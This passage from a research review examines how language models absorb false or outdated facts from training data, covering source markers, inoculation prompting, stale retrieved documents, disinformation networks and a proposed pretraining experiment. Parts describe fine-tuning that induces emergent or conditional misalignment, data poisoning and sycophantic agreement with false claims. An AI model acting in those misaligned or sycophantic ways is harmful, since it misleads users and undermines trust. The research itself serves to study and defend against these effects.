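Their arithmetic experiment tests the account more directly. They trained small transformers on equations from several imaginary authors, each of whom used either the right or the wrong meaning of each operator. When some authors were right about nearly everything and others wrong about nearly everything, the models could use a new author's record on some operators to predict whether that author would be right about another. When every author was right about a different set of operators, the models' predictions were much less consistent. A false claim about a capital might therefore do less harm if it came from an author whose other errors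 the model could recognise than if it appeared on an otherwise accurate page.

When models read conflicting claims, repetition may outweigh the credibility of the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models prompts with conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations. Eleven of the models preferred claims from both government agencies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

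### Web addresses in pretraining

Ordinary pretraining often leaves out the web address, the most obvious marker of a text's source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that a model trained on text without source labels must distinguish sources mainly by style. Allen-Zhu and Li had recommended adding domain names for this reason, and Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested the idea on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025).

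Researchers put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Its log loss on held-out text was no lower than that of an ordinary model trained on the same 160 billion tokens, which is another case where average loss did not reflect performance on questions. Replacing the domain names with meaningless codes worked too, so the main benefit seems to come from knowing which pages share a source.

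The model also answered differently depending on the web address in its prompt. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and 53.6% with 4chan's. This is roughly what the mixture formula predicts if pages from different sites give answers of different quality. However, Gao and colleagues did not add known falsehoods to particular sites, so they did not show that labelling a false page with its address stops the model from repeating the falsehood when a question comes without an address.

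Markers can also make useful knowledge harder for a model to use when a prompt has no marker. Models trained with addresses throughout did worse than ordinarily trained models when tested without addresses. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, they scored 61.5%, compared with 66.7% for ordinary training. Gao and colleagues added the final training stage without addresses to prevent this. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a related problem in models trained on artificial grammars. Models that had relied on source information became worse at inferring the source from a short context, which lowered their performance on some tasks.

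### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, researchers train a model with an instruction that asks for the behaviour they do not want, then remove the instruction at test time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model learned to write in capitals but almost never wrote in Spanish once the instruction was removed. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to insecure-code training data prevented most of the emergent misalignment that the data otherwise caused.

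Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the model already assigns Spanish a high probability, the Spanish words produce little loss, so training does little to change the model's general behaviour. To test this, they first taught a model that a character named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that named the characters worked as inoculation only after this training.

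Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, suggest that part of the effect may instead arise because the model learns to behave in the trained way only when the training prompt is present, whatever that prompt asks for. They found that irrelevant prompts, such as a statement about the rotation of Venus, suppressed some trained behaviours in five of seven experiments. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt often restored the behaviour they wanted to keep, but usually brought back some of the unwanted behaviour too. They still think that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds.

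*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports that view. Prompts that asked for the bad behaviour reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and some of the protection remained when the prompt was present at test time. If the behaviour had only become tied to the prompt, the prompt should have brought it back in full.

A model can also suppress a false answer without learning the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* applied inoculation prompting to models that agree with users' false claims about greatest common divisors. After fine-tuning, the models rarely corrected the claims.

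### When a marker works

These results differ partly because only some markers help the model predict what follows. The instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish words likely. A warning that the next story is false doesn't help the model predict that Ed Sheeran will win a race in it, so the model still has to learn that from the document.

In a short experiment outside their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the false claim before each document and did not train the model to predict that paragraph. This completely prevented the model from adopting the claim, even though they still trained it on the whole document. The paragraph had already supplied the information that the model would otherwise have had to store.

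Sutradhar and Roger used a similar arrangement to train their model that adopts claims from its prompt, putting each false fact in a marked field before the documents about it. After training on 10,000 facts, the model was given new false facts in that field. It acted on them without citing the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. Unlike the models fine-tuned on a single false fact, it also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. Web addresses fall between these cases because they can make a page's style and subject more predictable but rarely reveal a particular false birthplace.

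A marker placed after the claim should help less, because the model has already predicted the claim by the time it reaches the marker. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with quality labels or addresses at the end of pages reached ordinary performance with 20% less text, but labels at the start helped more on average. Position cannot explain why warnings failed in *Negation Neglect*, where they appeared both before and after the claims.

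The rest of the training text probably matters more. Suppose 90% of statements about the race follow a warning and name Sheeran, while 10% have no warning and name the real winner, Noah Lyles. A model that ignores the warnings does best by giving Sheeran a probability of 90%, for an average loss of 0.325 nats on the name. A model that uses them can bring this loss to zero. If every statement about the race follows a warning and names Sheeran, a model can reach zero loss without using the warnings, so the training text gives it no incentive to use them.

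Fine-tuning on a single false claim resembles the second case, while pretraining on well-known facts resembles the first, because plain and accurate statements of those facts are common. A warning might therefore protect what a model learns about the capital of France but not what it learns about an obscure engineer who appears only on pages that carry a warning. This is a prediction from the formula, and a small experiment by Mayne and colleagues gives a reason for caution. Training on many claims could have taught the model what the warnings meant, but the results were mixed or negative.

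Ordinary examples can produce this separation without any explicit marker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when a question mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The bad behaviour was largely limited to questions that resembled the bad examples, as the mixture formula predicts.

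Inoculated models can fail in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt brought back misaligned answers, even when they meant the opposite. This happened less when the training answers came from the model itself. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token as the marker, which should have been easier to keep separate. Prompts that negated the token still often produced the bad behaviour.

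A prompt seems more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if it produces activations like those of the marked training examples. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), similarity in activations predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did.

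## False and outdated facts in real training data

In the training experiments described so far, researchers chose how many wrong answers a model would see, but nobody controls how many appear on the web. If wrong answers are rare there, a model trained on unfiltered pages will seldom learn them, and the hypothesised vulnerability will matter little in practice.

### How often web pages contradict a textbook

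Mohri and colleagues briefly checked this. They chose four subjects from the MMLU exam whose questions contain very rare keywords, and searched Common Crawl for documents with those keywords. They then used GPT5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each document as supporting the right answer, refuting it, only related to the question, or unrelated. The table gives the average number of documents, presumably per question.

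| Subject | Support | Refute | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting documents outnumber refuting ones by at least 12 to 1. If each document counts as one vote, the right answer has a probability of 0.92 to 0.94 in the three science subjects, so even a perfect filter would lower the log loss by at most about 0.08 nats.

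These averages could obscure the questions that matter most, those with many refuting documents. An average of 0.23 refuting documents could mean that nearly a quarter of the genetics questions have one each, or that one question in a hundred has 23. In the second case, a model would probably learn the wrong answer to that question. There is also little evidence per question, since 78 to 93% of the matched documents were neutral.

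The choice of subjects also biases the sample towards true statements. Someone who writes about a rare genetic disorder has probably studied it and has little reason to lie. Rumours and bad health advice mostly use everyday words, which a search for rare keywords would miss. Textbook answers change slowly, so the sample contains few outdated facts.

GPT5-mini is an imperfect judge because it was trained on similar text and may miss errors that it learned from that text. Mohri and colleagues do not report comparing its judgments with human ones. They call the check an initial study and expect models trained on the full pool to learn inaccuracies in some rare cases. Their pool ends before 2023, so it probably contains little AI-written text. They expect the share of such text to grow but leave open whether it will do harm.

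### Capitals and office holders that change

Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to Akmola in December 1997 and renamed the new capital Astana in 1998. The city became Nur-Sultan in March 2019 and Astana again in September 2022. Pages from 2010 and 2020 therefore complete "The capital of Kazakhstan is" with different names. This is a conditional shift between years, even though both pages were correct when written.

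Suppose 65% of the undated statements about Kazakhstan's capital in a training set give Astana as the capital, 25% give Nur-Sultan and 10% give Almaty. The greedy answer is Astana, which was wrong in 2021 and became right in September 2022 without any change to the model. If the context includes the year, most of the conflict disappears, because people writing about the capital in 2020 mostly call it Nur-Sultan. The year serves as a source marker and turns the conditional shift into a covariate shift.

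Old pages stay in training data for years. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) looked up a million web addresses from the C4 collection in the Internet Archive and estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, but some were 10 to 20 years older than the collection. New crawls also bring in old text. According to *Dated Data* (2024), a 2023 Common Crawl snapshot contains many old copies of Wikipedia articles, some from as early as 2016. In the RedPajama training set, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, and a model trained on it was best at predicting Wikipedia text from about mid-2019.

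Early research on outdated models studied models trained without any newer text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of models on equal amounts of text. In each pair, the first model's training text ended in September 2017, while the second's also included text from 2018 and 2019. On articles from those two years, the first model's perplexity was 6 to 16% higher, and the gap widened with time. A model with 60% more parameters became outdated just as fast. The gap grew fastest for proper nouns and numbers, but some of it came from words that were new in 2018 and 2019, so it does not measure conditional shift alone.

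Two of their question-answering tests come closer to separating the two kinds of shift. When they asked models who held a government post in 2019, accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training text ended earlier. When they put a news article in the prompt and asked about its contents, a model trained on news up to the end of 2008 did as well on 2009 articles as a model trained on another year of news. So unfamiliar articles did no harm if they contained the answer, though this test covered a gap of only one year. The failures on government posts also came from missing text, whereas the hypothesis concerns training text with conflicting answers.

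van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested models whose training text did contain such conflicts. They asked OLMo 2 models, before any fine-tuning, to complete sentences about 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The models gave the current answer to only 4% of the prompts and a real but older answer to 81%. This is what we would expect from a mixture of years, because people have written "the most recent Summer Olympics" after every Games and meant a different city each time.

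The same models were much better at using a year in the context. After "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was", and after a year in the future it prefers "is" or "will". Across 13 models, the switch came on average within ten months of the end of the training data. OLMo 2's training data is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count how often each tense followed each year. These counts put the expected switch at 2020 for the first stage of pretraining and at 2024 for the second. The two OLMo 2 models switched at 2021 and 2022 after the first stage, and at 2023 and 2024 after the second. The models therefore roughly followed the frequencies in a real corpus, although this result concerns grammar rather than facts.

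The best evidence of conflict over facts comes from *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which collected 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024, including heads of state, company chiefs and sports coaches. It tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and all four gave the older name a higher probability in 53 to 54% of cases. That figure means little by itself, because a model with no information about either person would also give the older name a higher probability about half the time.

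Hossain and colleagues therefore kept only the cases where a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability once the question included a suitable date. In 4 to 10% of these cases, the model preferred the older name when the question had no date and the newer name when it did. The model had learned the newer fact but favoured the older one by default. The rate was highest for heads of state, at 7 to 24%. This may be because there is more old text about presidents than about coaches, but the researchers did not count it.

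### Whether current models have outgrown the problem

The largest recent models still give outdated answers by default. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. When questions about units the reform had merged into others gave no date, 12 of the models gave only the old answer 89 to 100% of the time. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so 6 to 70% of the time. Putting a post-reform date in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) reduced this to between 0 and 38%.

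Most of the models that had learned about the reform gave outdated answers to a plain question but current ones when the question mentioned the reform. The paper suggests that there may be more old text about the map than new, or that the models' training data may effectively end earlier than their developers report. It did not measure the training data, so it does not establish which explanation is right.

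A model may give an outdated answer because its training data lacked newer text or because older text outnumbered it. The answer looks the same in both cases, and an invented answer can look the same too. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on offices whose holders had changed after the models' training ended. The models' confidence could not distinguish the names of former office holders from invented names, but a probe on their activations could, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.99. Such a probe might help developers decide when to look up newer information, but it would not reveal how many old and new pages were in the training data.

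Older changes cause fewer errors. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on reversals in medicine, law, policy and software, where new guidance or rules had replaced old ones. All the models were nearly perfect on settled reversals, but on recent ones accuracy was 61% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the mixture formula if text with the new answer accumulates over the years, though the recent questions may also have been harder.

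### Popular misconceptions

Some false answers that are common on the web were never true. TruthfulQA, a test by researchers at Oxford and OpenAI, has 817 questions that invite such answers (*TriEval*, 2026). One question is which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. According to *DISCO* (2025), models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data.

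That explanation is plausible, but the question closely echoes Gillette's slogan, so a model may be completing a familiar phrase instead of making a claim about razors. To show that the model had learned a false belief, researchers would have to reword the question and compare how often the claim and its denial appear in the training text.

Counting would be difficult, because pages that correct a myth usually repeat it. An article might open with "Carrots give you superhuman night vision" and explain two paragraphs later that they do not. In the fine-tuning experiments on false stories with warnings, a denial within the sentence taught models the truth, but a warning elsewhere in the document hardly helped. If pretraining works the same way, some pages written to correct a myth could help teach it to models. GPT5-mini would presumably have classed such a page as supporting the truth.

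Older chatbots such as Alpaca, which Joshi and colleagues tested, did badly on questions of this kind. There seem to be no published TruthfulQA scores for the leading models of late 2026, but researchers still use the test. *CHORD* (2026), for example, uses it to study how to detect false answers, and notes that a fluent, common answer may be the false one.

A high score from a current model would not show that the model had resisted false text in pretraining. The questions and answers are free to download, so the model may have trained on them, and chatbot training may have taught it to be cautious. It could also score well by preferring denials, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove this clue by using false answers written to contain negations and hedges too.

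### False pages repeated by chatbots

The best-known case of web falsehoods reaching chatbots involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian disinformation. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, March 2025) reported on a study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard concluded that the network aims to influence chatbots more than human readers. It found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions.

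*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from April 2025, found a much lower rate. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, repeating each question in several sessions in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 referred to a Pravda website. Only four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim.

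The audit criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for relying on obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they mentioned it only to flag it as disinformation. The audit itself used only 13 questions, all asked on a single day. The gap between 33% and 5% therefore partly reflects which questions each group chose and what it counted as repeating a claim.

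Of the 34 references, 14 came in answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in answers to questions modelled on very specific Pravda stories. None came in answers about three broad claims that reputable news outlets had widely debunked. The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so a search finds mostly unreliable pages. The pattern resembles the prediction that false claims displace obscure facts more easily than well-known ones.

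But all four chatbots could search the web, and a link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the page while answering, not during training. The hypothesis concerns false text that changes a model's parameters, whereas a retrieved page enters the context, where it can mislead even a model whose training was sound.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* shows how strongly outdated retrieved text can affect a model's answers. GPT-5.5 answered 92 to 100% of the questions correctly without any retrieved text. When given a single outdated document, it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers to medical questions. Someone who saw only the final answers might have wrongly attributed these errors to the training data.

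Turning search off would better separate the effects of training from those of search. If a chatbot still repeats a false claim without search, the claim may have come from training, although the model could also have made it up or followed a suggestion in the question. The audit used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces and did not compare answers with and without search. It is therefore weak evidence that false pages in training data do no harm, and NewsGuard's result is similarly weak evidence that they do.

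### Why observation cannot measure the dose

Nobody has a matched pair of models trained with and without the Pravda network's pages. Most developers also keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot count the true and false statements about a subject or find out which pages a filter removed.

Open training data solves only part of this problem. Anyone can search OLMo 2's training data and count the pages that name each capital of Kazakhstan. But the facts with the most old pages also tend to be the best known, and people state them in more ways, so if models made more errors on those facts, the number of old pages might not be the reason. It is also hard to tell which facts have changed. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) re-examined two studies that disagreed about whether changing facts are easier to update in a model than stable ones. One of the studies had used Wikipedia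 edit counts to identify changing facts, but many of the facts it selected had stayed the same.

Equatorial Guinea may soon provide a cleaner case. A decree of January 2, 2026 made Ciudad de la Paz the capital in place of Malabo, which nearly all older text gives as the capital. As new pages accumulate, researchers with access to successive crawls could look for the share of pages with the updated fact at which models begin to name the new city. But successive models will also differ in size, filtering and later training, any of which could change the answer. To isolate the effect of the pages, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models on data containing different shares of updated pages.

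## An experiment that would test the hypothesis

None of the experiments described so far mixed false statements about facts into ordinary pretraining text while controlling how many true statements contradicted them. A research group could do this and test the claim about covariate shift for roughly what Mohri and colleagues spent on their experiments.

### What would refute each half

The first half is about adding irrelevant text. Let D be the ordinary training text, J the irrelevant text and M the number of parameters. The quantity to measure is

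gap(M) = lowest loss with D and J − lowest loss with D alone

Each lowest loss is the minimum loss on new text resembling D, over all training lengths and weight decay settings. Mohri and colleagues define the value of a dataset similarly, but they also take the best result over all model sizes. The hypothesis predicts that the gap shrinks to zero or becomes negative as M grows. If J never contradicts D and the gap stays the same or widens as M grows, the first half of the hypothesis is wrong. No experiment can cover every model size, so the conclusion has to be based on the trend.

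The researchers would have to decide before training how large a gap in loss would count against "highly resistant", for example 0.02 nats, because the phrase doesn't specify a threshold. They should also leave the first few tokens of each document out of the loss comparison. Recall of rare facts should be tested separately because it hardly affects the average loss.

The second half of the hypothesis is wrong if models still answer correctly when the proportion of false statements is high enough for the mixture formula to predict errors. If the training data contains two statements naming the same wrong capital for a country for every true one, all in the same contexts, the formula predicts that the greedy answer will be wrong. The prediction would fail if models of every size still named the right capital for most such countries. A correct answer at one false statement for every ten true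 ones would not count against the hypothesis, because the formula predicts that too.

The researchers would write the true and false pages from the same templates, so that the model can't recognise the false ones by their contexts. To check this, they would train a classifier to tell the two apart using only the words before the city's name. On unmarked pages, the classifier should do no better than guessing.

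### The training text

Most of the experiment would use invented countries, because any large corpus contains too many uncounted mentions of real ones. Each country would have a set of differently worded 50-token passages that name its capital.

With an invented country, however, nothing outside the training text makes one city the true capital. If most passages name the "false" city, a model that repeats it is following the majority. For half of the countries, the researchers would therefore add one passage placing embassies and ministries in the true capital for each direct true statement. The other half would have only direct statements, so that the researchers could see how closely the models follow frequencies when they have no other evidence.

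| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| True statements per country | 10, 100 or 1,000 |
| False statements for each true one | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 10 |
| Kind of error | Consistent (one wrong city) or random (spread over twenty) |
| Source marker on false passages | A notice that the passage comes from a novel, or a neutral line of the same length |
| Indirect support for the true capital | Present or absent |
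| Model size | 20 million, 170 million, 600 million or 1 billion parameters |

Leaving aside indirect support and model size, there are 51 combinations, three of which contain no false statements. Each combination has 20 countries, ten of them with indirect support, for a total of 1,020 countries and about 84 million tokens.

Everything except model size varies between countries, so a single training run can contain all the combinations. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tested this approach by including ten unrelated experiments in one pretraining run of 210 billion tokens. The experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens. On questions unrelated to the experiments, the resulting model scored 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a comparable model trained without them. Three runs, each with a new assignment of countries to combinations, would give 60 results per combination.

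*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable base corpus of 3.6 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with labels for the people, places and other entities mentioned. The paper also describes models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters trained on this corpus. Wikipedia contradicts itself less than the wider web does, so most of the conflict would come from the added passages, which would make up about 2% of the text.

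The researchers would then prepare four versions of the training text. The first contains the false statements. The other three replace them with an equal number of tokens of junk, extra true statements about the same countries, or ordinary Wikipedia pages. If answers get worse only after training on the first version, the cause is the content of the false statements and not the amount of added text.

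Testing the first half of the hypothesis, robustness to covariate shift, would take far more irrelevant text, either as much as the base corpus or four times as much. One kind would be strings of invented words, which are easy to recognise. The other would be true statements about the capitals of millions of further invented countries, in the same sentence patterns as the test passages. These statements contradict nothing, but they would be the harder test, because only the country's name distinguishes their contexts from the test questions. They also resemble the biographies that did so much harm in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

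### Predictions for three kinds of learner

The next table shows the probability that each of three idealised learners assigns to the true capital, along with its greedy answer. The first learner follows the mixture formula and uses markers correctly. The second does the same but also favours the city that fits the indirect passages. The third matches frequencies and ignores markers. Every row assumes that indirect passages are present, that the learner has seen enough text to learn the facts, and that the question has no marker.

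| Training text about the capital | Matches frequencies | Prefers coherent facts | Ignores markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements, with or without junk | Near 100%, true city | Near 100%, true city | Near 100%, true city |
| 0.5 consistent false statements per true one | 67%, true city | Above 67%, true city | 67%, true city |
| 2 consistent false statements per true one | 33%, false city | Above 33%, either city | 33%, false city |
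| 10 consistent false statements per true one | 9%, false city | Above 9%, probably false city | 9%, false city |
| 10 random false statements per true one | 9%, true city | Above 9%, true city | 9%, true city |
| 10 consistent false statements per true one, all marked | Near 100%, true city | Near 100%, true city | 9%, false city |

Without the indirect passages, the second learner has no basis for favouring either city, so it behaves like the first. The difference between the two groups of countries measures how much a model relies on coherence. If a model still gives the true capital when false statements outnumber true ones two to one, but only for countries with indirect passages, then false statements could mislead a model about isolated facts but not about facts that many other pages imply.

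A model that has only partly learned a fact will give some probability to cities that no passage named, so the ratio between the probabilities of the false and true cities is more informative than the percentages in the table. If the training data contains two false statements for every true one, a model that matches frequencies should give the false city twice the probability of the true one, however much probability it gives to other cities.

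### What to measure

The main measure is the true capital's share of the total probability given to all candidate cities. The list of candidates has to be short. When Krestnikov scored Wikipedia paragraphs against about 2,800 possible names, an 86-million-parameter model trained without any false text gave the correct name only 5.6% of the probability. Forty cities per country would be enough, and countries with no false statements would show how much probability still goes to cities that no passage named. The invented names should all have the same number of tokens, because shorter names tend to be more probable.

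The next measurement is the model's greedy answer, first to a prompt worded as in training and then to prompts with new wording, such as "The government of Andoria sits in". A negated sentence also helps to test whether the model has learned the fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on plain statements about invented countries, including "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". Afterwards the models gave the capital almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is", because they had learned that the words occur together rather than the fact itself.

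The same models answered every direct question correctly, but only 35 to 39% of questions that combined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. When the training passages expressed the facts indirectly, through a puzzle about colours, accuracy on the combined questions rose to between 81 and 93%. A model in the capitals experiment might therefore name the false city when asked directly and still place the parliament in the true one. The training passages must not include the location of any invented country's parliament, so that the model has to infer it. Small models may fail such questions even without false statements, so the results should include only countries whose parliament the model locates correctly in the clean version.

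### Setting realistic doses

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) give the closest published guide to the number of statements needed. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about 120 invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased. Every exposure raised the probability the model assigned to the facts in the passage, but the model lost part of the gain as it trained on other text. The gains were smallest for facts that the model had to combine from several sentences, but those gains generally faded more slowly.

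The retained gain fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training time. Chang and colleagues extended the lines to estimate when the gain from ten exposures would disappear. Their estimates correspond to about 13 to 135 billion further tokens for the later checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model, and 70 billion to 1.1 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter model. These are long extrapolations from about 6 billion observed tokens. The estimates suggest that a model won't learn a fact, however long it trains, if the exposures are too far apart.

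In one pass over the capitals corpus, ten statements would be about 370 million tokens apart, close to the 400 million in this study. Ten is therefore a sensible lower dose if the batches (the text processed in each training step) are large. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, the gain was estimated to disappear dozens of times sooner. Gottesman and colleagues used batches about 128 times smaller than Chang's original ones, which might be too small for a model to retain ten scattered statements. Mohri and colleagues' half-million-token batches would be safer.

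The higher doses matter for comparing model sizes because, in the Wikipedia models, greater size improved recall mainly for facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages. Returns diminish as the dose grows, at least in fine-tuning. When Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, its rate of belief in them was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

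A pilot run could refine these numbers. Bordt and Pawelczyk wrote a controller that checked the probability the model assigned to certain invented facts every 1,000 steps, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in the training data. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. The same method could find how many true statements a model of each size needs in its training data to learn a fact that false statements could then displace.

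### Counting statements about real countries

A second group of real countries would connect the results to the Copenhagen example. The researchers would first have to count the true statements already in the corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) provides a search engine that counts word sequences of any length in a trillion-token corpus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the engine predicts a next token by finding the longest ending of the context that occurs in the corpus, then dividing the number of times the token follows that ending by the number of times the ending occurs. If "The capital of Palau is" occurs 20 times and "Ngerulmud" follows it 18 times, the estimate is 90%. This is the mixture formula's prediction for that exact wording. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) extends exact search to internet-scale collections.

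Exact search misses paraphrases, and searching by name returns passages about other things with the same name. A search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the animal and the football team. Gottesman and colleagues instead search for passages labelled with the entity they mention. This found more correct passages than searching by name for 66 to 80% of the entities they tested. More than 97% of its results were correct, compared with as low as 27% for a name search that included every alias. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer was also the best predictor of whether a model answered correctly. But France and Paris can appear in the same passage even if Paris isn't described as the capital, so someone would still have to check which results contain the fact.

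If a trained model gives an unexpected wrong answer, a tool like *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which was built for OLMo models, can search the training data for the same words. A match would show that the model could have copied the answer, but not that the matching passage caused it.

### Confounds

If false passages replace ordinary pages, any harm could come from the loss of those pages. Adding the passages to the corpus instead makes the model train for longer. Reserving the same positions in every batch for the experimental text avoids both problems. All four versions then contain the same base corpus in the same order and differ only in what fills those positions.

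Training for four passes over the text quadruples the number of exposures to each statement without changing the ratio of false to true statements, but it also lets the model memorise particular passages. Chang and colleagues found that models tended to forget facts faster when trained on exact duplicates than on paraphrases. The researchers should therefore write new paraphrases for each pass, and compare models after one pass and after four.

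Later text has more influence on the finished model. When Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint numerical patterns to some of the training text, the later patterns were easier to detect at the end of training. The experiment should therefore spread true and false statements evenly over the run. An extra pair of runs could measure how much the order matters, with all the false statements in the first half of training in one run and in the second half in the other.

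Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments in a shared run may affect one another if they target similar behaviour, and here the experiments for all countries target the same behaviour. Training on conflicting claims about hundreds of capitals might lower the model's confidence in all capitals. To test for interference, they briefly continue training an existing checkpoint, with about 1% of the text taken from one experiment, and check whether the results of the others change. A full run with only the consistent, unmarked errors would be a stronger check.

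The training data would include marked false statements and unmarked true ones about the same countries, so the marker would help the model predict which version follows. Warnings failed in fine-tuning when the data contained no contradicting true statements. The experiment should therefore include a small additional group of countries that appear only on marked pages, to test whether the marker works without such statements.

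The mathematical experiments used different problems in different conditions. To avoid this, Krestnikov suggests selecting the problems in advance, using a separate random stream to choose the errors, and saving the absolute probabilities. All three are easy to do in an experiment that uses facts about countries.

### Cost

Mohri and colleagues' experiments used more than 20,000 hours of H200 GPU time, and single runs took from under an hour to two or three days on eight GPUs. Training a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. At an assumed but realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU, that is a little over two days on eight GPUs, in line with their longest runs.

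| Part of the experiment | Runs | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| False statements: four versions of the text, four model sizes, three assignments of countries, four passes | 48 | 1,300 |
| The same with one pass | 48 | 300 |
| A check with 3 billion parameters: two versions of the text, four passes | 2 | 400 |
| Irrelevant text: five mixtures, four model sizes, three training lengths of up to 16 passes, two weight decay settings | 120 | 17,000 |

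The total is about 19,000 hours, and testing the second half of the hypothesis takes only about a tenth of that. Testing the first half takes longer because finding the lowest loss means training on the largest mixtures for a long time. These figures exclude pilot runs, failed runs and the few extra runs suggested as checks on confounds.

### From small models to large ones

The results for false statements should carry over to larger models better than those for irrelevant text, because the mixture formula does not depend on model size and Krestnikov's results for a consistent false rule held in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers could publish a forecast based on the smaller models before training the 3-billion-parameter ones. A correct forecast would support extrapolating somewhat further, but leading models are far larger and train on thousands of times more text.

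Some results would probably change with model size. Chang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than their smaller one, so larger models might learn an obscure falsehood from fewer pages. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's shared run, only models with at least 546 million parameters could solve mathematical word problems. Answering the questions about the parliament may also require a larger model, so a failure at 170 million parameters would be weak evidence about a current chatbot. Larger models may make better use of source markers too.

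A way to study larger models with less compute is to insert the passages late in the pretraining of an open model. Chang and colleagues needed about three days on eight A100s, an older type of processor, for 2,500 steps, and Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for such experiments on OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The model would already know the real capitals, and the false statements would come last, so this would probably overstate the harm from falsehoods scattered throughout pretraining. Using invented countries would avoid the problem of prior knowledge, but the false statements would still come last.
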